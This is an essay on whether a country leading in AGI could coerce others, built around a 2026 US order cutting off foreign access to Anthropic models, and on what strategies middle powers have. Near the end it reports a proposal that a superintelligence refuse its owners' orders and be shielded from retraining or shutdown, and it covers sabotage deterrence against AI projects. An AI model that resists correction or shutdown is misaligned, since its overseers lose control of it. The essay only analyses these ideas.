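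Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available. Anthropic said it disagreed with the order and that the weakness Amazon had found was minor. In later tests, it found that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

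Allies reacted angrily. *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (The Next Web) reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools without warning, and that Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption. The European Commission objected to discrimination against partners. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the dispute "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). The Edge Singapore reports that Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the American government saw Europe as an enemy, and that the French left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon refused to let France become a "digital colony".

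At a G7 summit in France that week, officials discussed letting "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, use the best American models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory, with nothing agreed.

Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of approved users. Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20 and quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, telling staff that the government was approving access one customer at a time. OpenAI treated the arrangement as voluntary, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it should not become the long-term default. By 8 July the government had tested the model and lifted the limits, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

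Lutnick also relaxed the order against Anthropic in stages. On 26 June he let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it to American operators of critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos while Anthropic and the government discussed whom to admit.

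### Control without a demand

The fifth condition, that the state itself, not just its companies, controls access, clearly held in this case. A letter from one cabinet secretary cut off access to two of the world's best models within hours. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

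The order's legal basis was weaker than the quick compliance suggests. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such remote use, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, but a government that needs leverage for only a few weeks may get what it wants before a court rules.

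The episode is incomplete evidence for the control claim because nobody is known to have asked a foreign government for anything in return for access. Britain's request for an exemption gave Washington a good opportunity to demand concessions, but there is no report that it did. The stated worry was about hackers and spies, and the order affected American users as much as foreign ones, which made it poorly suited to putting pressure on other countries.

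Anthropic, on the other hand, made promises after the cut-off, but it is an American company and made them to its own government. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) committed it to giving the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, reporting serious misuse quickly and setting aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation.

The "trusted partners" idea could have led to political conditions. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) interprets it as access for those who accept American terms of use and oversight. If those terms had covered only security, they would have resembled the rules that buyers of American fighter jets already accept. A requirement to drop Chinese suppliers would have been closer to a forced concession.

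A similar requirement appeared in August, in a different setting. Reuters saw a draft State Department letter warning 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American AI coalition and a Chinese one. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the letter was meant for countries that had signed a joint statement on AI or joined the American supply-chain partnership. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called this coercion.

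The August draft letter is better evidence of a political demand than the June order, because Washington would have used it to tell governments which side to take. But the penalty was exclusion from a coalition, and the reports do not mention cutting off any country's access to models. Washington did cut off access in June, but without a known demand. No public evidence shows it combining a political demand with a cutoff or the threat of one.

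### Why a threat might fail

A threat is worth less if the target doubts that the leader will carry it out. If q is the chance that it will, the most the target should concede is:

C = q × (V − W)

If the chance of a cut-off is 20%, the factory that could lose $110 would give up no more than $22 to avoid it. The June order probably raised q, since Washington showed that it would cut off close allies over a fairly small security problem. But that cut-off ended after 18 days. At a rate of $110 a year, the factory would lose only about $5 in that time, plus the trouble of restarting. A hospital or a bank under cyberattack might suffer serious harm much sooner.

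A threat against one country would be easier to carry out without affecting Americans, so the effect Lutnick's order had on them makes a repeat less unlikely than it might seem. His order covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States, whereas companies could mostly apply an order against France by checking customers' addresses. AI companies already refuse to serve some countries.

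The history of economic sanctions gives a rough idea of how often threats succeed. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors counted at least partial success in about a third of 204 cases. The political scientist Robert Pape had earlier examined 40 successes claimed in a previous edition and accepted only five. Both counts may understate what threats can do, because they leave out governments that gave in before sanctions were imposed. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that allies concede more readily than rivals, because they worry less that the other side will use a concession against them later. If he was right, Germany and Japan might concede to an AGI leader more readily than China would.

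Carrying out a threat to stop sales would also cost the leader money, especially if prices are high. Suppliers that compete and sell AI to the factory at about cost would lose almost no profit. A monopolist charging $79, as in the earlier pricing example, would lose $69 in profit. But the companies' shareholders would bear most of the loss, and a government that cared more about a dispute than about their profits could stop sales anyway.

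American AI companies could keep losing sales after access returned. At the G7 summit, according to WOKV, President Macron of France warned that these companies might lose value if Washington could switch off access like a light. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the order suggested the administration's policymakers no longer valued the thinking behind their own programme to export American AI. The companies that the Commerce Department selected for that programme in November have to persuade foreign ministries to rely on services that the department has shown it can interrupt.

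Anthropic and OpenAI objected to the order in public but complied. They had good reason to comply, since the penalties were severe and no other government could protect them. In the Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982, by contrast, European firms could defy Washington because their own governments ordered them to deliver. An American AI company might fight harder if a president ordered it to punish Spain over a tax, but it could still lose, because American export law allows controls for foreign policy as well as national security.

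Congress can make such orders politically difficult. On 18 June, two members from each party sent Lutnick a dozen questions, including what evidence he had and whether open-weight models that anyone could still use had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They wanted answers by 26 June, the day he began to relax the order. There is no evidence that the letter caused this, and Anthropic had been negotiating with the department throughout. An order that affected foreigners but not American businesses might provoke much less opposition at home.

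The most serious limit is probably that each threat encourages customers to prepare for the next one. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the June ban showed how over-reliance on certain models leaves countries vulnerable, and other governments began discussing paying for alternatives.

Governments have a reason to pay, because companies acting alone would prepare too little. Suppose the factory could keep its old methods in working order for $5 a year. It would then earn $100 instead of $60 in a cut-off, so the expense is worthwhile only if the chance of a year-long cut-off is more than one in eight. Most owners would probably take the risk. Their government has more at stake, because every factory that keeps its old methods also reduces what a foreign power can demand of the country.

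In the simplest version of the model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, which covers financial services, each country expects the hegemon to coerce it, so it subsidises a domestic alternative and shuts out the hegemon's service. Every country ends up with a small, inefficient system and is worse off than if there had been no coercion and no defence against it.

The leader can therefore gain by promising restraint. Suppose Germany could pay $15 a year per factory for a substitute that would let each factory earn $140 without the leader's AI. With it, the leader could demand at most $30, leaving each factory $125 after the cost of the substitute. Without it, the leader could demand the full $110 and leave each factory $60, so Germany should buy the substitute. But if the leader could credibly promise never to ask for more than $40, Germany would do better not to buy it, because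 each factory would keep at least $130. The leader would get $40 per factory instead of $30.

Such a promise is hard to believe when one official can change the terms by letter. When Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

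## What bargaining power and substitutes would other countries have?

A government that can't trust the leading country's promises needs an alternative to that country's AI, or something to threaten in return. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, doubt that most countries have enough of either. Four months before the American order of June 2026, they warned in *Foreign Affairs* that AI could reduce much of the world to "technological vassalage".

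### How a country might lose its independence

According to Winter-Levy and Leicht, the United States and China have about 90% of the world's computing power and employ 70% of its top machine-learning researchers. Companies with more compute train better models, attract more users and earn the money to buy still more compute, so the gap tends to grow. Other countries rent access one query at a time. Losing that access would do limited damage today, because few hospitals or power grids need frontier models to function, but the damage would grow as more of them came to rely on these models. A country that avoided AI would still face AI-assisted crime and more productive foreign competitors.

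The weakest step in the argument is the claim that AI, unlike weapons or energy, cannot be stockpiled. A country that owns enough chips and has downloaded an open-weight model has stored AI much as Germany stores gas. Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that a local copy falls behind without updates and that chips need replacing. Falling behind matters a great deal to a bank whose attackers use the newest models, but much less to a tax office that can write its letters well with an old one.

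Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes a more detailed path to the same result. The scenario, by Daan Juijn and seven co-authors, begins with real events and then imagines the next five years. In 2027 criminals use a powerful open-weight model to extort organisations, and those that have switched to weaker European AI can't defend themselves. Washington and Beijing respond by banning open frontier models, which removes Europe's fallback. In 2028 the United States makes the Dutch stop selling older chipmaking machines to China, and Europe gets nothing in return.

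A shortage of compute leads Washington to ration AI by country in 2029. American cloud companies halve the compute they allocate to most of Europe, and too few European governments vote to retaliate. The next year the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and toolmakers and turns car plants into robot factories. By 2031 Europe's only remaining leverage is ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and the White House demands control of it. Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China or decline in isolation.

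Part of this scenario came true two days after it appeared, when Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's model, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. The scenario had placed such a block in 2029. It was evidently right that an American government might do this, but an 18-day cut-off is weak evidence about whether Europe's economy would collapse.

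*Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* objects that the scenario depends on a chain of uncertain premises. AI must spread through society within years, the leading models must stay well ahead, and their advantage must be worth the price Europeans pay for it. The ban on open models is especially important, because without it Europe would keep an alternative. China would also have to give up its best means of winning foreign users during a race with the United States. A wave of crime might persuade both governments to accept the ban, but that is far from certain.

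### Four possible worlds

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, are less fatalistic in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). They argue that the right strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on how far the best systems outperform open or cheap ones (the frontier premium). Combining these two factors gives four scenarios, with different consequences for dependence.

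| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Risk of dependence | Strategy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Severe, because no substitute keeps up | Control something the leader needs |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Moderate, because several suppliers compete | Reorganise firms and government quickly |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Serious, but with time to respond | Bargain for good access while building a substitute |
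| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Low | Spread cheap models through the economy |

Believers in AGI expect Chokepoint World. In it, American companies learn to block distillation and protect their research, while export controls preserve their advantage in chips. The gap with China grows rapidly, and Washington has the means and a reason to keep the best systems for itself and a few others. This is the only one of the four worlds in which something like Europe 2031 seems likely.

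In Transform or Die, a country could replace a hostile supplier within months, so slow adoption would be a greater danger than a cut-off. Its firms could lose their markets to foreign rivals that reorganised sooner, which would make the country poorer but wouldn't put it under anyone's control. In Tiered Access, favoured allies would keep getting the best models while others got older ones, but a project that took five years to catch up might still be worth starting. If progress were slow and the premium small, AI would be much like today's office software, and the control claim would mostly fail.

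The two variables are linked. Winter-Levy and his co-authors note that training methods that need enormous compute could produce both rapid progress and a large American advantage. More simply, if open models stay six months behind, they miss three times as much progress when progress is three times as fast. The lag of a few months measured in 2026 could therefore fit Transform or Die at first and Chokepoint World later, even if it stays the same length.

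Governments have to choose a strategy before they know which scenario they face. The Carnegie framework recommends controlling a supply-chain chokepoint because it is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those where middle powers face the greatest danger.

### Machines, chips and minerals

ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Winter-Levy and Leicht consider this a particularly strong position because chipmakers need ASML's machines and expertise continuously. They contrast it with India's large stores of professional data, which would give India little leverage once an American company had bought or copied them.

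But a Dutch embargo would take effect slowly. An AI company can end a service in hours, while chipmakers could keep using their existing lithography machines, at least until they needed ASML's engineers or spare parts. Suppose losing AI services cost the Netherlands $1 billion a week from the first day, and a Dutch embargo cost the United States $5 billion a week, but only after six months. The Netherlands would have lost more in total until the 33rd week. Few governments could wait that long while their hospitals and banks struggled.

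The embargo would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea before its intended target, because they buy most of ASML's advanced machines. Their factories make chips and memory for American companies, so the Dutch would need their cooperation or would have to harm them too. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop it from making new ones. That would hurt everyone, but it means the Dutch don't have exclusive control over the supply of machines.

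Taiwan's position looks even stronger, because TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips. If it stopped, American companies would run short of new chips within months. But Taiwan relies on the United States to deter a Chinese invasion, so a threat to withhold chips from Americans would not be very believable. South Korea and Japan have the same problem to a lesser degree. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, which will gradually make Taiwan easier to replace.

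The best recent evidence that counter-leverage works is China's use of rare-earth controls in October 2025. Within weeks, China and the United States reached a truce in which China paused the controls and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China could hurt American manufacturers quickly and did not depend on the United States for protection, a combination few middle powers have.

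The episode also shows how using such leverage weakens it, since Washington then sought critical minerals from many other countries. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a workshop held with Carnegie in June 2026, calls leverage a potentially depreciating asset because a country may be able to use it only once before its customers look elsewhere. A country may therefore gain more from a chokepoint by not using it, as long as other countries believe it would.

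Smaller niches give much less protection. Bennett School (2026) describes Vietnam's plan to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years. That would bring jobs and revenue, but if a supplier with 8% of a market disappeared, buyers' costs would rise by only about 4%, assuming they could substitute other suppliers moderately well (σ = 3 in the earlier formula for lost suppliers).

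Countries may also have bargaining power if they control the factories and robots needed to turn a model's designs into goods. Winter-Levy and Leicht think these could make Germany, Japan and South Korea newly valuable to the United States, which has less manufacturing capacity than China. Leicht later proposed integrating American AI laboratories more closely with European industry.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks this would be a trap. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, asks who would control the combined system once a European factory ran on an American model, and expects the answer to be the Americans. Europe would contribute its industrial data and get "more dependency", moved from the cloud into the factory. Her objection is strongest if the laboratory can learn the factory's methods and offer them to its competitors.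 If several laboratories had to compete for the factory's business and the factory kept its data, the bargain would look much better. (She also objects to the term "middle power", which she thinks puts Europe in the position of a supplicant.)

### Building a frontier model together

The most direct substitute for the leader's AI is to build one's own. No middle power is likely to be able to afford this alone, so *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates what a coalition would need to spend, which is about $500 billion over four years. Between $275 billion and $300 billion of that would pay for roughly three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them, which would use five or six gigawatts of power. Another $25 billion would buy talent and technology from existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Leicht warns that his figures for chips could be off by a lot,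 though he thinks they have the right order of magnitude.

He would run the project like a private AI company, with governments providing most of the money and owning most of the shares. Each member would appoint a senior official to deal with it. The coalition would begin with the European Union, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. The three founders produce about $25 trillion a year, so the project would cost them around half a percent of that annually. If losing access to AGI would cost them 5% of output, the project would pay for itself by preventing the losses from less than five months without access.

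American opposition is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. Nvidia's chips are subject to American export law, so Washington could refuse to license three million of them for a project meant to escape its control. It could also threaten tariffs or offer one member a private deal to leave. Leicht suggests making members commit most of their money in advance, with no right to take it back. That might keep members in, but it would also discourage countries from joining.

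*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more hopeful. It argues that the compute European and similar countries already have, plan or could soon build would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years. It also acknowledges that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take much more investment. A country that matched the leader once would have a useful fallback, but in Chokepoint World its model would be out of date within months.

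Leicht offers the plan both to readers who want to carry it out and to those who will take its difficulty as proof that it can't work. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to his essay, praises its honesty but warns that the essay could become a case for doing nothing. A government that can't reach the frontier may still gain from a less ambitious model as a fallback. But while Chinese developers publish strong models for free, a joint project would mainly be insurance in case they stop.

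### National projects and who supplies them

Many governments have chosen smaller projects of their own, usually called "sovereign AI". France and Canada support companies that train their own models. Other governments buy data centres where foreign models can run under local law. This protects them against foreign courts demanding data, but not necessarily against a supplier ending its updates.

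*Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers found that sovereign AI products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often leave countries dependent on American technology. Countries gain control over where the computers are and whose law applies, but not over the underlying technology. The Stanford workshop memo adds that many national plans lack clear funding and technical expertise. Such projects can raise a country's measured share of sovereign AI without making it less vulnerable.

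National AI projects can still be useful. A data centre in France with chips that France owns could normally run an American model and switch to an open-weight one in an emergency. Its value as a backup depends on details that announcements seldom mention, such as who holds the administrator passwords and whether local staff have practised the switch. Training those staff may do more for independence than building a mediocre national model.

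Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that several working together can preserve meaningful choice. Chatham House recommends that such groups harmonise their purchasing standards and buy compute jointly. This is cheaper than Leicht's project and less likely to provoke Washington, though the workshop memo predicts that American officials would respond to an organised alternative by courting its members one at a time.

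### Open models and rival suppliers

An open-weight model is the cheapest fallback, but the countries relying on it don't control whether the next one is published. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to some advanced AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht doubted that the US government would tolerate free models about four months behind the frontier, because they give anyone dangerous capabilities and undercut American companies that need to sell their own models. Governments can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. But if publication stopped, those copies would become outdated, and the advantage of frontier models over them would grow as fast as the frontier advanced.

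A country can also play the two leading powers against each other. Malaysia and much of Southeast Asia have sought AI investment from both. Chatham House gives the example of Japan, which relies on American chips and cloud services while supporting Japanese-language models for its own government. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* suggests that Europe's lack of alignment might be a strength, because Europe has a large market that AI companies want and better relations with both powers than they have with each other.

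A second supplier helps a country less if that supplier can also exploit it. Suppose the factory in the earlier examples, which earned $170 a year with American AI and $60 after losing it, could earn $150 with Chinese AI on normal terms. The Americans could then demand at most $20. But once they had cut the factory off, the Chinese supplier would be its only alternative to earning $60 and could demand nearly $90. An owner who foresaw this would give the Americans almost as much as if China didn't exist. Winter-Levy and Leicht likewise warn that a country cut off by one provider might have to accept exploitative terms from another. Countries can avoid this by agreeing on terms in advance or by using downloaded models whose price nobody can raise.

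Each leading power may also stop tolerating customers who deal with the other. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the White House was judging allies by how they could help it win the AI race. A draft American letter the next month would have told 35 countries to choose a side. Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the technical skill to manage several systems and face no immediate threat to their existence. Other countries may be able to hedge only until one of the powers makes them choose.

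The opposite approach is to align closely with one power and negotiate good terms. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy to win advanced models and a large American data-centre project. It depends on American technology, but Chatham House considers it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That is plausible while Washington needs Gulf money and electricity. But alignment can also give the stronger power leverage over its partners. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* argues that Washington gains this leverage through Pax Silica, an American supply-chain partnership, because members come to depend on what the partnership builds.

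### Adopting AI quickly

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's view that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. Adapting a frontier model costs far less than training one, and if AI turns out to be cheap and widely available, the countries that adopt it best will gain most.

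Fast adoption also gives a country more to lose. It is a good strategy in Transform or Die and Adopt for Advantage, where another supplier could replace the first, but in Chokepoint World it would give the leader more power unless the country had something to offer in return. An adopter can reduce this risk by choosing systems that make it easy to switch models. Chatham House recommends requiring such compatibility in government contracts, building real independence in defence and essential services, and arranging replacement suppliers in advance. Each of these measures makes adoption slower or less convenient, so firms will probably neglect them unless governments require them.

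### Trading help for guaranteed access

Forethought published a plan for middle powers based on Washington's greatest need, help in beating China. Nobody knows which country would build superintelligence first or win the industrial race that followed. Under the plan, middle powers could offer the United States chips, diplomatic support and military help in exchange for access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. If Washington refused, they would turn to China and sell it the chips and machines instead.

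The plan adds several ways to make the bargain hold. Countries could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, which would also give AI companies more bargaining power against their own government. They could also invest in those companies once shares were on sale, or adopt so much AI that cutting them off would cost the companies a great deal of money. *Europe 2031* also recommends hosting compute, with a target of 15% of the world's total by 2031. *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* calculates that this would require 55 gigawatts, up from about 2, and more electricity each year than Germany used in 2024.

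According to the same critique, the access would probably not be secure even then. A guarantee that holds only while Washington gives up nothing to honor it "is not a guarantee at all", and in a shortage American officials might serve American customers first. The countries in the coalition would also compete with each other for the same chips. Hosting still gives a country some bargaining power, because its government could seize the building. But the chips would be of limited use without the model's parameters, or if an operator abroad could lock them.

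The plan depends mostly on a credible threat to turn to China, which only some countries can make, and only for some goods. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China partly under American pressure, and could relax the restrictions. The threat is barely credible from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, or from Japan, which relies on American forces to protect it from China. A country that did switch would also replace its dependence on the United States with dependence on China, which may treat it no better. The Forethought paper acknowledges that openly threatening to supply China with chips is far outside normal politics, and predicts that this will change only as leaders grasp the stakes.

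If bargaining fails, the plan's second stage is for middle powers to demand that any American superintelligence refuse to attack or subjugate other countries, even if its owners ordered it to. The United States could still grow far richer than everyone else, so in principle it would give up little. But the promise would bind only if Americans could not retrain, replace or switch off the system, so any leading country that accepted it would be giving up power to a machine as well as to its allies. The plan's author admits that this condition might seem insane to Americans and would be very hard for outsiders to verify.

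### Threatening the leader's AI projects

Some strategists think rivals would stop a country from gaining such a lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that other powers would rather sabotage a superintelligence project than wait, because a state that controlled a superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals, and one that lost control of it might endanger everyone. If every government expects sabotage, none will make an open bid for dominance.

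The threats escalate from spying on a project to covert sabotage of its training by hackers or insiders, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then missile strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They argue that data centres are hard to protect, since burying one would add years and enormous cost without keeping out hackers or disloyal staff.

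Under proposals to keep deterrence stable, governments would tell each other what steps they would take, put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary AI services. They would also keep advanced chips away from reckless states. The proposals draw on a comparison with the Cold War nuclear stand-off, which both sides maintained by treaty, for example by limiting missile defences in 1972.

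The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly which improvement in AI makes a project intolerable, and the same data centre can be used to train a new model and to serve customers. A country might therefore wait too long for certainty, or attack early and start a war over an ordinary commercial system. Sabotage might also only delay the project, because developers keep copies of their parameters and better algorithms reduce the compute they need. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening the other side's cities, whereas an attack on a data centre leaves its owner fully able to retaliate.

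For most middle powers, MAIM isn't a realistic option. Canada can't credibly threaten to bomb data centres in Virginia, and Britain's nuclear missiles come from a stock it shares with the United States. China can make the threat, and smaller countries might benefit if China slowed the leader. Forethought suggests giving allies "kill switches" that would let them disable American data centres if Washington withdrew access. Washington would presumably have to agree to this while it still needed those allies, and it would have obvious reasons to refuse.

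Even if deterrence worked perfectly, it would not prevent economic dependence. Hendrycks and his co-authors are concerned with a sudden bid for military dominance. A country whose AGI slowly became indispensable to foreign banks and factories might never do anything that justified an attack, and any customer country that did attack would be attacking its own supplier.

### Countries with little to offer

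Most of these strategies assume that a country has something the leader wants. The Netherlands has lithography, South Korea has memory chips and factories, and the European Union has a market of about 450 million people. The workshop memo adds India's data and Brazil's energy, but says it is unclear what leverage other states would have. Malawi makes no chips and spends too little on AI for the loss of its business to matter to an American company. *The Race Worth Winning*, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published, similarly distinguishes middle powers, which have working economies and bureaucracies to transform, from the least developed countries, which have much less.

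Minerals are the main exception, though owning them is not enough, because a threat to withhold them is most useful to a country that can survive doing so. Congo could in principle threaten to hold back cobalt, but it depends on the revenue and on the foreign companies that run many of the mines. The country leading in AGI could wait for months, while the Congolese government might not be able to pay its soldiers.

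Poor countries have some protection in the short run because they rely less on AI. A clinic that keeps paper records loses little when a service in California stops. But that protection comes from poverty and disappears as the clinic improves. Small open models that run on cheap hardware may be the best compromise, since they would bring some of the benefits and nobody could switch them off. The memo also describes philanthropic organisations arranging access to American AI for particular uses in poorer countries. This helps, but it leaves those countries relying on a donor as well as a supplier.

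The leader could also make a small, poor state its client by providing free AI for the state's schools and hospitals. This might cost the leader almost nothing, and the state's vote at the United Nations counts as much as Germany's. The state could get better terms by negotiating jointly with its neighbours, as developing countries sometimes do when they buy vaccines. The African Union has 55 members, and a supplier that would hardly notice losing Malawi might be more reluctant to lose the whole group.

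## Would a leading state choose to make clients of others?

Even a country with no leverage can run its own affairs if the leader has no wish to interfere. The argument's seventh condition is therefore that the leader would use its power, and the main theories of international relations make conflicting predictions about whether it would. Scholars developed these theories to explain wars, alliances and trade, and most of them explain rivalry between great powers better than a great power's treatment of its small customers.

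### Pressing an advantage

Offensive realism is the most pessimistic of the theories. Its best-known advocate, John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago, assumes that no authority stands above states, that every great power can do others military harm, and that no government can be sure what another intends. He concludes that the strongest state is the safest, so great powers try to gain power at each other's expense. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2004), he wrote that the most powerful states try to dominate their own region and keep rivals from dominating other regions.

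If he is right, a country with AGI would keep the technology from its main rival and use its lead before it faded. How it would treat allies is less clear. Washington might want Germany and Japan to be rich and well armed, since they could help contain Russia and China, and dictating their tax laws would do little for American security. But Washington would try hard to stop them from selling China anything important, and their reliance on American AGI would make that easier.

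Mearsheimer thinks oceans are the main reason no state has dominated the world, because it is hard to land an army on a rival great power's territory. AGI services would cross the ocean by cable, so a leading state could gain influence over distant countries without facing that obstacle, though it could not conquer a nuclear power that way.

Defensive realists accept most of Mearsheimer's premises but think a state that reaches for dominance usually provokes resistance and ends up less safe. Mearsheimer partly allows for this. As The National Interest's *The Best Defense* points out, he doesn't claim that all states seek hegemony all the time, and a failed attempt can cost a state the power it already has.

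His forecasts have a mixed record. In 2004 he expected India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Russia and Vietnam to join the United States in containing China. Japan and India did move closer to Washington, but Singapore still deals with both sides, and Russia announced a "no limits" partnership with China in 2022. He was right that China and the United States would become rivals, but he was less reliable about which side other countries would take, and that question matters more here. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, he concedes that the best reason to doubt his predictions is the limits of social science theory.

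### Coalitions that might form too late

Balance-of-power theorists expect other countries to resist a state that becomes too strong. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz (2000) gave two reasons to expect one state's dominance to be short-lived. The dominant state weakens itself by taking on too many tasks abroad. Even if it acts with restraint, weaker states worry about what it will do later, so they build up their own strength or form alliances.

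Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, and that how threatening a state seems depends on its distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as its power. This gives an AGI leader a selfish reason to treat other countries gently. Walt's chapter in *America Unrivaled* (2002, edited by G. John Ikenberry) made a similar case for American self-restraint as a way to keep other countries from balancing against the United States.

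American dominance after the Cold War was a long test of the theory. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that this dominance was durable and peaceful. *World Out of Balance* (2011), which he wrote with Stephen Brooks, found little evidence that other states were balancing against the United States, whether with weapons or by milder means. Waltz had guarded against this objection by admitting that the theory could not predict when a new balance would form. China did become a serious rival, as he thought it might, but it took decades and did so mostly by growing at home and trading with the United States, without leading a grand coalition.

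Nuno Monteiro calculated in *Unrest Assured* that the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. Its opponents were mostly much weaker states with no great power to protect them. If an AGI leader behaved similarly, Germany might face little coercion while a small, defiant country faced a great deal.

Rivalries among the followers can also prevent a coalition. Waltz quotes a European diplomat who said, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." Poland or the Netherlands might likewise prefer to rely on an American AGI rather than a French one, because the United States is at least far away.

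The most important objection in the case of AGI is that balancing might work well against a slowly growing lead but be useless against a fast-growing one. Suppose other countries together have three times the leader's resources but need four years to organise a joint project. If the leader's resources double relative to theirs every ten years, they will still have more than twice as much as the leader when they are ready. If the leader's resources double relative to theirs every year, they will have less than a fifth as much.

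Rivals who saw this coming might act sooner. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight possible futures, chosen for their importance rather than their likelihood. In one, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that the American lead will become irreversible and takes radical action first, perhaps against Taiwan. The paper compares this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor while under American sanctions. A fast lead could therefore result in war rather than turn other countries into clients. However, Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could improve stability.

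### Leaders that provide and leaders that promise

According to hegemonic stability theory, an open world economy works best when one leading state maintains it. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because Britain could no longer keep markets open and lend in a crisis, and the United States was unwilling to. The political scientist Robert Gilpin agreed that leading states create order, but he emphasised in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that they do so in their own interest. He expected their advantage to erode as their costs rose and their technology spread.

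A generous leader might use AGI to find flaws in software that the whole world uses, as Project Glasswing began to do on a small scale in 2026, or to detect new diseases early. These are shared goods, because a repaired program protects friendly and unfriendly users alike. But a supplier of AGI can refuse any customer, so the leader could be Kindleberger's kind of hegemon in cybersecurity and Gilpin's kind in the AGI market. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane doubted that cooperation needs a hegemon to keep it going. If he is right, other countries would not have to accept one state's dominance to have order.

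Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presents an AI version of benevolent hegemony in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His argument is mainly military and concerns superintelligence, which he thinks would soon follow AGI. In 1991 a technological lead of 20 to 30 years helped an American-led coalition destroy much of Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

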